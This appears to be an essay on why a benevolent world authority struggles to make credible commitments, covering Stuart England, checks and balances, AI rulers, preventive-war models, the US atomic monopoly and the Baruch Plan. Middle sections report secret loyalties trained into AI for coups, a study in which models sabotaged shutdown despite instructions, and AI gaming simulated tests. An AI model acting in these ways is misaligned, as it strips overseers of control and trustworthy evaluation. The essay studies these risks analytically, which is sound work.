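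Daron Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explained why citizens can't reliably pay a dictator to give up power. Courts can enforce a contract between two companies, but not one against the person who controls the courts. A dictator who is paid while still in power can keep the money and go on stealing, and if he gives up power first, the citizens can stop paying him. A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the general point. Groups achieved better results when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when some players had more of these than others and when using them meant redistributing power.

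*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) made seventeenth-century England the classic historical case. The Stuart kings were constantly short of money and broke promises to get it. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that his lenders renew the loan. He then paid nothing for several years, and the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. He also sold the new title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number, but he went on to sell more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. Judges who ruled against the Crown could lose their jobs, as Chief Justices Coke and Crew did.

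The kings had a good reason to keep their word, since a reputation for honesty would have brought them cheaper loans. North and Weingast explain that this wasn't enough, because a ruler in a desperate war cares little about borrowing on good terms in ten years if he might not be on the throne by then. A promise that rests on reputation is therefore weakest in an emergency, when people most need it to be kept.

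After the revolution of 1688, the Crown began to keep its promises. Parliament now had to agree before the king could change the terms of a loan. It controlled new taxes, and soon gained the right to audit how the government spent them. Judges kept their posts during good behaviour instead of at the king's pleasure. Lenders noticed. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. Normally a borrower who suddenly wants far more money has to pay more for it, so the fall suggests that lenders saw much less risk of default. (North and Weingast grant that economic conditions also contributed to the growth of the debt, but doubt that these can explain its speed.)

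North and Weingast credit a threat and a bargain with enforcing the new promises. Written rules were not enough on their own, since the Stuarts had evaded plenty of those. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, Charles I and James II, and a third could expect the same if he broke his promises. In exchange for a greater say in government, Parliament also gave the new king, William, enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. Parliament's motives were no purer than the king's, so it might have become the new tyrant. But spending needed a proposal from the Crown, a grant from the Commons and the assent of the Lords, and independent courts limited all three.

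Much of this depended on people with the means to resist. North and Weingast think the original uprising against Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army like the kings of France and Spain. William arrived in 1688 with a Dutch army, but nobody could send such help to the subjects of a world authority. The promises also mainly protected people rich enough to sit in Parliament or lend to the government. However, a world authority would have no foreign wars to pay for, so it would escape the pressure that most often led kings to break their word.

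### Guarding the guardians

A defender of world government can reasonably argue that the English solution would work inside a world authority. Bostrom's definition allows individual officials to be removed, as long as nothing can threaten the authority's supremacy. A world parliament could dismiss a world president without threatening the world government, much as a national parliament can dismiss a prime minister without endangering the state.

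This only works if somebody makes the president leave, and that raises the old puzzle of who will guard the guardians. If an inspector watches the ruler, someone has to watch the inspector, and so on. In 1788 James Madison, defending the new American constitution in *Federalist* No. 51, proposed having the branches of government check each other. Each would have the means to resist the others, and its members would have a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also counted on the division of power between the federal government and the states. His design is meant to work with ambitious people in office, so it depends much less on finding saints.

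Separation of powers still fails if one person captures the separate branches without abolishing them. In the 1680s the Crown gave many English boroughs new charters that changed who could choose their members of Parliament. These boroughs then elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whig opposition. Parliament still existed, but it had almost stopped acting as a check on the Crown. North and Weingast think the scheme might have left the Crown nearly unrestrained if James II hadn't then turned on his own supporters and driven them to join the other side, a mistake that people designing a constitution can't count on a ruler making.

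Dividing power would also sometimes leave a world authority unable to act, because three bodies would have to agree. Advocates want such an authority largely for emergencies, such as someone building a weapon that could kill everyone, so its designers would be tempted to give the executive special powers for these cases. A president who decides what counts as an emergency could then use those powers against the other two bodies.

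### Soldiers who can refuse

Every formal check on rulers has rested on a more basic one, their need for officials and soldiers who will obey. No ruler can personally arrest a million people or collect their taxes. David Hume observed in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, because they far outnumber their rulers, and that governments therefore rest on opinion. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to seize control of the Soviet Union, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

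This check is unreliable, and soldiers have obeyed terrible orders throughout history. But a tyrant must still keep many people loyal or frightened, and any of them might change their minds.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if advanced AI systems can plan operations, monitor dissent, run ministries and control weapons, a small group would no longer need thousands of people to go along with it. They describe several ways this could happen. The head of a state or a company could openly replace human staff with AI systems that answer to one person. Someone with access to the training process could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone but later serves that person. Copies that armies and governments had bought would have the same loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

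It would be especially tempting to automate the police of a world authority. The authority would already have the right to use force everywhere, and machines would look like a sensible way to save money and to avoid officers who take bribes or beat prisoners out of anger. But a president who ignored a vote of dismissal would have to persuade human officers to ignore it too, whereas with machines the president would only have to control whatever determines whom they obey.

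Automation could also help, because designers could build machine soldiers to refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do. Davidson and colleagues recommend defences along these lines, such as rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties and shared access to powerful systems. But people would have to agree on what counts as an illegal order and check that the machines follow that standard. Machines running copies of one system are also likely to share the same flaw, whereas an officer who is uneasy about an order can talk to colleagues who have consciences of their own.

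### When the ruler dies

A good ruler eventually dies, and the system has to produce another. If each benevolent ruler has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance that the next ten successors are all benevolent is about 35% (0.9^10). Ten successors reigning for 25 years each would rule for 250 years.

The Roman Empire had one of the better records of keeping power in good hands. Four emperors in a row, beginning with Nerva, passed power to an adopted heir, and historians traditionally count all four heirs as good emperors. The last heir, Marcus Aurelius, had a surviving son, Commodus, and passed power to him. Commodus fought as a gladiator and was strangled in a conspiracy.

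But death removes bad rulers as well as good ones. The LessWrong post *Singleton*, whose author admits to not being a social scientist, notes that the Soviet Union and China both improved after Stalin and Mao died. It gives an informal impression of history in which dictatorships are less stable than people fear, regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent transition, and severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. If a bad ruler has a 10% chance of being followed by a good one, and a good ruler has the same chance of being followed by a bad one, the world spends about half its time under each in the long run. That is better than steady decay but falls far short of reliable benevolence.

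It is hard to judge how far any of this applies to a world authority. The same author points out that Soviet-bloc governments might not have fallen if their people had had nowhere to flee to, and that Britain might not have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France. Isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan are a closer match, but there has never been a large, modern democracy cut off from the rest of the world. A ruler with ageing treatments or a sufficiently loyal machine might never have to hand over power at all.

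### Making the ruler a machine

Some people would avoid these difficulties by giving the job to an AI with fixed aims. It wouldn't age or have children to favour, and if its aims really were fixed, power wouldn't change them. Its makers could also test it in many simulated crises and inspect its workings before putting it in charge, which no selection panel can do with a politician.

A machine might even solve the commitment problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that highly capable AI might let countries make binding commitments. It could also let a government make binding commitments to its citizens. If a machine controlled the treasury or the army and would release them only for lawful purposes, it could enforce the constitution against the ruler. But in practice the machine would then hold the highest power,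 at least whenever it and the human ruler disagreed.

The proposal depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its designers intend. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence might escape human control and take the top place in the international order itself. They think a race to build one would make this more likely, because competitors would neglect safety. Someone seizing power could also put an AI in charge by accident. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, one participant points out that a person attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to carry it out, and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, because most people oppose the plan. A misaligned system could then very easily keep the power for itself.

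Current AI systems don't always follow instructions. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave AI models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they could finish. Several of that year's leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly told not to interfere with it. With some prompts, the rate of sabotage reached 97%. The situation was artificial, small changes in wording altered the results a lot, and the models may just have been completing the task, as they were trained to do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these models want to survive, but much better evidence that plain instructions don't reliably control them. A constitution for an AI ruler would consist partly of such instructions. Rendall and colleagues also cite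 extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier systems into breaking their rules, and ambitious people everywhere would have a motive to manipulate an AI that ruled the world.

Better engineering may fix these faults, and the evidence does not show that alignment is impossible. But advance testing cannot fully show how a person or a machine would rule. A capable system might recognise a simulated crisis and behave well for the examiners, as a candidate does for a selection panel, and no simulation gives it actual control of the world.

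Even perfect alignment would not settle whose aims the machine serves. If it does exactly what its makers specify, the makers are choosing for everyone, and the calculation about the thousand candidates applies to them too. They would also have reached their position by winning a contest between companies or governments. They would have to resist temptation only until the machine was switched on, which is easier than staying honest every day for thirty years as a ruler. But they would face that temptation when a few lines of specification could give them everything.

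The designers would also have to decide whether anyone could change the aims later. If nobody can, any mistake in them is permanent, including moral mistakes that seem obvious only to later generations. But anyone who can change them has the power that the machine was supposed to keep out of human hands. The designers could require several independent bodies to approve any change. That would be Madison's arrangement again, so the bodies might collude, one faction might capture them all, or they might fail to agree while the machine was doing harm.

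## Why rivals would have reason to strike first

Even if a project had overcome all these difficulties and was about to produce a benevolent world authority, other governments would have to decide what to do before it was finished. According to the Foresight Institute chapter, a country that expects someone else to take over the world soon, whether an AI or a person who controls one, has an interest in destroying them first.

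Rivals would have reason to strike first even if they were wrong to believe that a takeover was imminent. A company might mistakenly announce that its system will be able to disable every foreign army by next spring. Foreign governments couldn't safely wait until spring to find out, because if the claim turned out to be true, it would be too late to do anything. The chapter therefore treats the expectation of an imminent takeover as an existential risk in itself.

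Peterson and colleagues find a similar danger in a plan for preventing attacks with advanced nanotechnology. Engineers will probably be able to design and simulate such machines well before anyone can build them. Countries could use that time to openly design a shared worldwide network of devices that detect and stop attacks, and agree to switch it on at the same moment. But one country might be able to build the system first and use its lead to attack. Fear of this alone would give each country a reason to strike first, which Peterson and colleagues call a "Hobbesian trap". They see no simple answer to it.

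Neither work weighs the gain from attacking against the harm from the war in any detail. That harm could be enormous, so the argument needs an explanation of why a rational government would ever accept it.

### Why rational states fight

Wars destroy things, so two governments that know how a war would probably go should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would destroy 20 of that value. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

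The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. One is that each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and an incentive to bluff. Delaney points out that AI adds to this problem, because satellites can show how many tanks a country has and roughly how large its data centres are, but not what algorithms run inside them. The other is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither side has secrets and both agree on exactly how strong each is.

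Preventive war is an example of this. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a rising state and a declining one would both prefer a guarantee of restraint to a war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. It doesn't have to think the rising state is unusually greedy to distrust it, because the stronger side will gain by breaking its word.

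Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to make the declining state attack. The rising state will later keep at least as much as it could take by force, so it can credibly promise its rival only the rest. If it will soon be able to take nearly everything, it can credibly promise almost nothing. The declining state attacks if that promise, plus everything the rising state can hand over today, is worth less to it than fighting now.

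The speed of the shift in power matters too. Suppose war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and both states care almost as much about the distant future as about today. In Powell's model, the declining state then prefers to fight if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points in one step. But in another model he discusses, states never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, because they can keep adjusting the bargain. This is one argument for building a world authority by gradual integration.

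Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that large, rapid economic shifts in power are very rare, so this mechanism may explain few ordinary wars. But a technological breakthrough that gave one state sole power would be an extreme shift of this kind.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The world produces 1 unit of benefits in every period, for ever. A rival values a benefit next period at 0.9 times the same benefit today (economists call 0.9 the discount factor), so the whole future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Another state, the leader, will gain sole power next period unless the rival attacks now. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would cost it 3 in total, and the winner takes everything from then on. To the rival, fighting is worth:

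0.5/(1 − 0.9) − 3 = 2

If the rival waits, the most the leader can give it today is everything the world produces this period, which is worth 1. From next period it gets whatever share, s, it can expect under the authority. All the world's output from next period onwards is worth 9 today, so waiting is worth at most:

1 + 9s

The rival strikes if this is less than 2, which happens when s is below 1/9, or about 0.11. A rival that now has half the world would therefore accept losing more than three quarters of its share rather than fight.

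If power weren't shifting, the rival would have much less to fear. It could fight next period on the same terms, so it could insist on at least 0.2 each period, which is worth 2 over the whole future, the same as war. Under a world authority it would have no bargaining power, and its share would depend entirely on what the authority chose to give.

Powell's general condition gives the same result. Suppose the leader would also have an even chance in a war today and would lose 3 by fighting. Each side can then secure 2 by fighting, so peace would save the two sides 10 − 4 = 6 in total. Next period the leader will be able to secure all the world's output, which is worth 9 today, so its position is about to improve by 9 − 2 = 7. War follows because this improvement is larger than the 6 that peace would save.

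The example probably makes attacking look better than it is, because it assumes that the winner of the war gets the whole world. A government that only wanted to stop the project would gain much less. If victory just restored its half of the world, fighting would be worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and it would wait even if it expected nothing from the authority. It would attack only if its losses from doing so were below 1.5, perhaps by using sabotage. So the example gives more reason to expect limited attacks with small losses, or attacks by rivals with ambitions of their own, than all-out war from governments that want to be left alone.

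### Why good intentions may not be enough

Suppose the authority promises the rival a share of 0.3 and means it. If the rival were certain of this, waiting would be worth 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, nearly twice as much as war. But if it thinks the authority will keep its word only with probability p, and that it would otherwise get no share, waiting is worth 1 + 2.7p. This is less than the value of war, 2, when p is below about 0.37. A rival that sees a one-in-three chance of the promise being kept would therefore attack, even though the project would have treated it well.

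The authority's real intentions affect the rival's choice only if they affect p, and a leader will struggle to give the rival good evidence of them, since a selfish leader would make the same promise. Fearon finds the same difficulty in a bargaining model where one government can announce what it would fight for. The government would make any announcement that led the other side to demand less, whether or not it was true, so the other side learns nothing from it. A leader could send a more convincing signal by doing something a selfish leader would refuse to do, such as letting foreign inspectors halt the project.

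Delaney suggests two other remedies. One is much better lie detection, which could show that leaders intend to follow the treaties they sign, but not that they or their successors would still intend to in thirty years. The other is an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This would be better because the promise would no longer depend on who was in office, but outsiders would have to check that the refusal was genuine and that nobody could retrain the system later.

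A rival government could also believe the promise and still object to it. The value of the share in the example depends on how the people who decide whether to go to war judge it. An authority that cared equally about everyone might make most of a country's citizens better off while removing its ministers and generals from power. Powell shows that a ruling faction can rationally choose a war that leaves its country worse off if winning would make the faction more likely to stay in office. The Foresight Institute chapter treats first-strike instability as a special case of this kind of resistance, since people with a stake in the existing system will oppose whatever threatens it.

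### How fear of an attack can cause one

The leader can work out that its rivals have reason to strike first, so each side's fear gives the other a further reason to hurry. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could be caught in this cycle, in which each side's fear of what the other fears multiplies the chance of war.

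The table gives one government's payoffs in another invented example of how this might work. The other government's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 2 | 1 |

Both governments like mutual peace best. But if one of them thinks there is a chance q that the other will attack, waiting is worth 3(1 − q) to it and striking is worth 2(1 − q) + q, or 2 − q. Striking is the better choice once q exceeds one half. If being struck while waiting is worth −6 instead of 0, perhaps because the victim would lose its independence for good, waiting is worth 3 − 9q, and striking is the better choice once q exceeds one eighth.

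With a threshold this low, small fears can be enough to start a war. Suppose each government thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is determined to attack, which is below the one-eighth threshold for striking first. But each also thinks that if the other is peaceful, there is a 5% chance that it will panic and strike. The total chance of attack is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, which is above one eighth. Both governments now have a reason to attack, even though both prefer peace. Once either realises that the other has reached the same conclusion, it will be almost certain that the other is going to attack.

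Fearon notes that Powell has argued that no such spiral can occur between rational adversaries. Fearon himself finds it far-fetched that two states which both liked peace best would fail to coordinate on it, since they could simply talk. That reply works for payoffs like those in the table, but it fails if a successful surprise attack is better than peace. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. If striking a waiting rival is worth 4 rather than 2, striking is the better choice whatever the other side does. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter the gunslingers either, because a dead victim can't retaliate. A bid for sole power makes such payoffs more likely, since a successful first strike may win control of the whole world.

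Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift in power, because a state that waits lets its opponent go first. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, no peaceful division is stable when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself, since even in July 1914 leaders don't seem to have reasoned this way. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

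War can also start without anyone deciding to start it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that the chance of accidental war probably rises in a crisis. Forces go on alert, and each side, fearing that the other may strike first, becomes quicker to react to a false alarm. A crisis may have been dangerous even if it passed without war.

Governments can create such risks on purpose. A threat to do something that might get out of hand is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war. Schelling considers exposing both oneself and an enemy to a 1% risk of disaster for each week that the enemy refuses to comply. At that rate, the total risk over a year would be about 41%. Rivals could use blockades and military alerts in this way to make a project stop.

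### What could hold a rival back

These calculations show when a government has a reason to attack, but governments often don't act on the reasons they have. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. There are also several specific reasons to think a rival would wait, and each changes a different part of the worked example.

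Nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war above the 3 assumed earlier. If the cost is 4 or more, fighting is worth at most 1, which the rival can also get by accepting today's output and then submitting. So the rival waits, even if it expects nothing from the authority, unless it thinks subjection is worse than nothing. If it values life under the authority at −0.1 a period, waiting is worth only 0.1, and it fights at any cost below 4.9. People who expected persecution might well value subjection that way. But a country's losses in a full nuclear exchange would surely exceed half the value of the world's future, so the threat of retaliation is a powerful objection to the idea that rivals would deliberately start one.

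Deterrence is weaker if the leader's project threatens the weapons themselves. Schelling noted that deterrence depends on how many missiles would survive a first strike. If a strike destroys four fifths of them, a country with 200 missiles has 40 left and a country with 20 has only 4. A technology that could find and destroy nearly all of a rival's missiles would leave the rival with a deterrent it had to use soon or lose. If its missiles remained safe, it could still resist the leader, who wouldn't yet have a world authority. Maintaining such a balance also costs money, and Powell shows that a state may prefer war to paying for deterrence forever. In the example, a rival with half the world that had to spend 0.35 a period on arms would keep only 0.15, worth 1.5 over the whole future, less than the 2 it expects from war.

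A rival has less reason to strike now if the leader might not take over next period. Suppose the rival has half the world until the takeover and nothing afterwards. If it waits one period, it gets 0.5 and can still strike later if the takeover hasn't happened. Waiting is better than striking now unless the chance of a takeover next period is above one in six. Delaney puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage above 50%, while one of his readers puts it below 10%. If superintelligence were due next period, a rival who agreed with Delaney would strike, and one who agreed with the reader would wait. Another reader expects other governments to see even superintelligence mainly as a harmless commercial product whose military uses grow slowly. Those governments might never notice a point at which they had to act.

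Side payments change only what the rival receives today, and the example already gives it everything the world produces this period, which is 1 unit. If the rival expects nothing later, that is still 1 unit less than it could expect from war. The leader would have to offer something else worth that much that it couldn't take back once it was supreme, and a supreme authority can take back nearly anything. Fearon describes an older solution, in which a state that gained territory allowed others compensating gains so that none fell too far behind. The leader's equivalent would be to share the technology that gives it its advantage. This could well prevent a war, but if the leader shared enough for rivals to keep resisting, nobody would gain sole power.

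Shared control fits the original aim better. If rivals help run the authority and can block its decisions, they have more reason to expect a decent share, which raises both s and the probability that they believe the promise. The 0.3 promise needs a probability of only 0.37, which a real veto might provide. Peterson and colleagues argue that simultaneous deployment by many parties would be the most trustworthy arrangement because it depends least on any single institution staying honest. But their Hobbesian trap arises before deployment, when one party might pull ahead and strike. Any state left out of the arrangement would also face the same choice as before.

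Finally, rivals might join the leader. Each one that joins weakens those that remain and lowers their 50% chance of winning. Once that chance falls below 40%, war is worth less than 1 and a rival submits even if it expects nothing in return. Governments that foresee this may hurry to join while they still have something to offer, as small states have often done with great powers. The commitment problem would remain, because the new allies would have to trust the leader to reward them even when it no longer needed them. But a government might prefer a doubtful reward to a war it would probably lose. Joining also takes time. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who observes that a rapid shift in power gives a declining state less time to find allies or come to terms with its rival, and makes a military response more likely.

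## What happened when states sought or feared sole power

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Some people wanted it to use this lead to stop the Soviet Union from building one, and others wanted it to found a world government.

This is the closest historical case to a test of the argument about striking first, but the roles differed from those in the worked example. America was ahead, but its lead was temporary, so it stood to lose by waiting. Most of the public talk of preventive war therefore came from the American side.

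### What people said for preventive war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known proposal. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, traces how it changed. On 1 September 1945 Russell wrote to a friend that to save the world, America would have to make war on Russia within two years and "establish a world empire by means of the atomic bomb". He added that he wouldn't dream of advocating it.

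Seven weeks later Russell was advocating something close to it. In the magazine *Cavalcade* on 20 October, he proposed a democratic confederation whose members would give up the right to arm and make war on their own. He thought war would be justified if the Soviet Union still refused to join after time to think. "A casus belli would not be difficult to find," he wrote, in a passage Blitz quotes in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* Russell attached conditions to such a war: the opposing state had to have resisted peaceful persuasion, the war had to be winnable without exhausting the winners, the world government had to be democratic, and the purpose had to be a system in which wars were less likely.

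On 3 December 1947 Bertrand Russell told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", and that he was inclined to think Russia would give in. But nine days earlier he had written to Einstein that frightening Russia was the only hope of peace, and a slender one. After the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, he stopped predicting in public that the threat would work. He still wanted to make it, but in May he wrote privately to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

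Bertrand Russell damaged his reputation most with a statement he made on 20 November 1948, after a talk at Westminster School in London. He said that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy, the alternatives were a war before it had atomic bombs, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported a call for atomic war. Russell denied having urged immediate war, and in 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

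Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's position. Blitz says Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war, and compares him to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession. Perkins calls it a conditional form of preventive war, and thinks only the Marseille letter recommended a threat that Russell expected to fail. Perkins later replied to Blitz that he didn't mind which name people used, as long as they understood that Russell wanted the West to fight unless the Soviets agreed to international controls.

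The name would have mattered even less in Moscow. Russell said in 1959 that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called, and a government that receives an ultimatum has to plan for the possibility that the sender means it. The American diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave the Soviet leaders unable to back down, even if they could see that backing down was sensible. Blitz finds no sign that Russell ever dealt with this danger.

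*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. In 1947 James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, called the period before any rival could attack America with such weapons "our years of opportunity". In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy or have its atomic facilities destroyed by American atomic bombs. According to a later magazine report, the mathematician John von Neumann said that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

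Even so, the advocates were a minority. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, calls it remarkable how few people in responsible positions even raised the idea before 1949. It also counts Winston Churchill among the supporters, though he was out of office at the time.

### Why the United States didn't attack

The American atomic monopoly was much weaker than it looked. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and that it had trouble assembling and delivering them. The planners also didn't know where to aim them, because the Soviet atomic facilities were scattered over a huge country and American intelligence about them was poor.

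Even without an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union could deter an American attack because its army could retaliate against America's allies in Europe. American forces had shrunk quickly after 1945, and a government paper of January 1951 put American military strength at about a tenth of the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that a preventive strike would have led to general war, with the Soviet Union occupying Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They roughly estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American troops.

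American officials also thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. This fits the theory of preventive war quite well, since these officials expected America's lead to shrink slowly. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible intelligence about Soviet progress could have changed the debate, which would mean that the peace held partly because Washington was badly informed.

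*Historical Trends on Preemption* casts doubt on the purely military explanations. If there were too few bombs, President Truman could have ordered more. If the army was too small to protect Europe, that was because the government was relying on its nuclear monopoly, which gave it more reason to preserve that monopoly. Some people said that bombing couldn't make a country surrender, but Japan had just surrendered after being bombed. The report concludes that the most important reason was moral, since Americans didn't see themselves as people who start wars.

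These objections have some force. A government determined to attack could have prepared for it, but it would have had to start years earlier, while voters were demanding that the troops come home. Moral opposition to preventive war also weakened, but support among the American public grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and a war would have been more dangerous. Fear seems to have made people more willing to strike even though a strike made less sense by then.

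In April 1950 NSC-68, which set out American strategy for the Cold War, rejected preventive war. Blitz quotes its reasoning that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", that many people abroad would doubt the war was just, and that it would be hard to create a satisfactory international order afterwards. The last point is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to establish a benevolent world authority by conquest, because the victor would have to govern people who had just seen it take power by force.

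Historians disagree about how much Stalin feared the American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he didn't appear to fear its destructive effects and thought he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, he was very frightened and hid it. Both agree that he put enormous effort into building his own bomb. He had little chance of destroying the American programme, which was an ocean away, and good reason to expect that he could match it. So a rival who feared another country's sole power responded by racing instead of attacking, as the theory predicts he would. How reassuring this is depends on whether a future rival could also hope to catch up.

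### The Baruch Plan

While some Americans were discussing war, their government offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the government's plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he began (Williams 2005). The plan would have given an international body supreme power over the most dangerous technology of the time, though it would not have created a world government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it an early, serious attempt at international control.

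Baruch had started from a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal finished in March 1946. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading expert. The experts thought inspection alone would fail because a uranium mine or a reactor can serve both peaceful and military purposes, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the dangerous plants, and do its own research, including on weapons. Countries could keep power stations fuelled with "denatured" material, which people then wrongly believed could not be used in a bomb.

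The experts also planned for the arrangement's collapse by having the authority spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left without any while its rivals seized the ones on their soil. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. America would have handed over its information, plants and bombs in stages, with the bombs last.

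Baruch made this tougher. He left more of the mining to private companies, and he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. That punishment could include atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He also wanted an early survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, before America had given up anything comparable.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

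| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | Survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all atomic bombs |
| America's bombs | Given up at the end | Given up within three months |
| Control | International authority, with inspection and licences | Two committees under the Security Council |
| Punishment | By other states, with no veto | By each state's own laws |
| If the deal collapses early | America keeps its bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | America has no bombs and the Soviet programme may continue |

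The last row shows why each government distrusted the other's sequence. Henry Wallace, then the American Secretary of Commerce, described the problem from Moscow's side to Truman in July 1946. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch, he said, was asking it to show both before America decided whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway and lost little.

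The survey was also a military danger to the Soviet Union, because American planners lacked a good list of targets there and inspectors would have drawn one up for them. But Stalin was secretly building a bomb, and without inspectors Washington would have had no way to tell. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring system could have given America enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their existence.

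Stages can make a deal easier to accept by keeping each concession small, but they also create more points at which the deal can fail. If a plan has four stages, and there is a one in ten chance at each that somebody pulls out, the chance that it breaks down before completion is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Each government will then care a great deal about who would be exposed if that happened, and governments that trust each other less than this example assumes will care even more.

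Baruch was probably wrong to make the veto his main issue. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war whatever the Security Council had decided. Abolishing the veto would not have weakened the Red Army. But the veto mattered to the Soviet Union both symbolically and practically. America and its friends had most of the votes at the United Nations, and a Soviet scientific adviser, D. V. Skobeltsyn, predicted in 1946 that any international authority would in reality probably be American.

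Even a completed plan would have left America with an advantage, because its knowledge of how to make a bomb, unlike the rest of its monopoly, could not be handed over to be destroyed. *Historical Trends on Preemption* notes that only Americans had ever gone through the whole process, so they would probably have won any race to rearm if the agreement later broke down.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then neither superpower was negotiating in earnest. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American government had given up hope by the middle of the year and continued for propaganda, and that the Soviet government wanted propaganda too, as well as any information it could get about the American programme. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given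 up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his.

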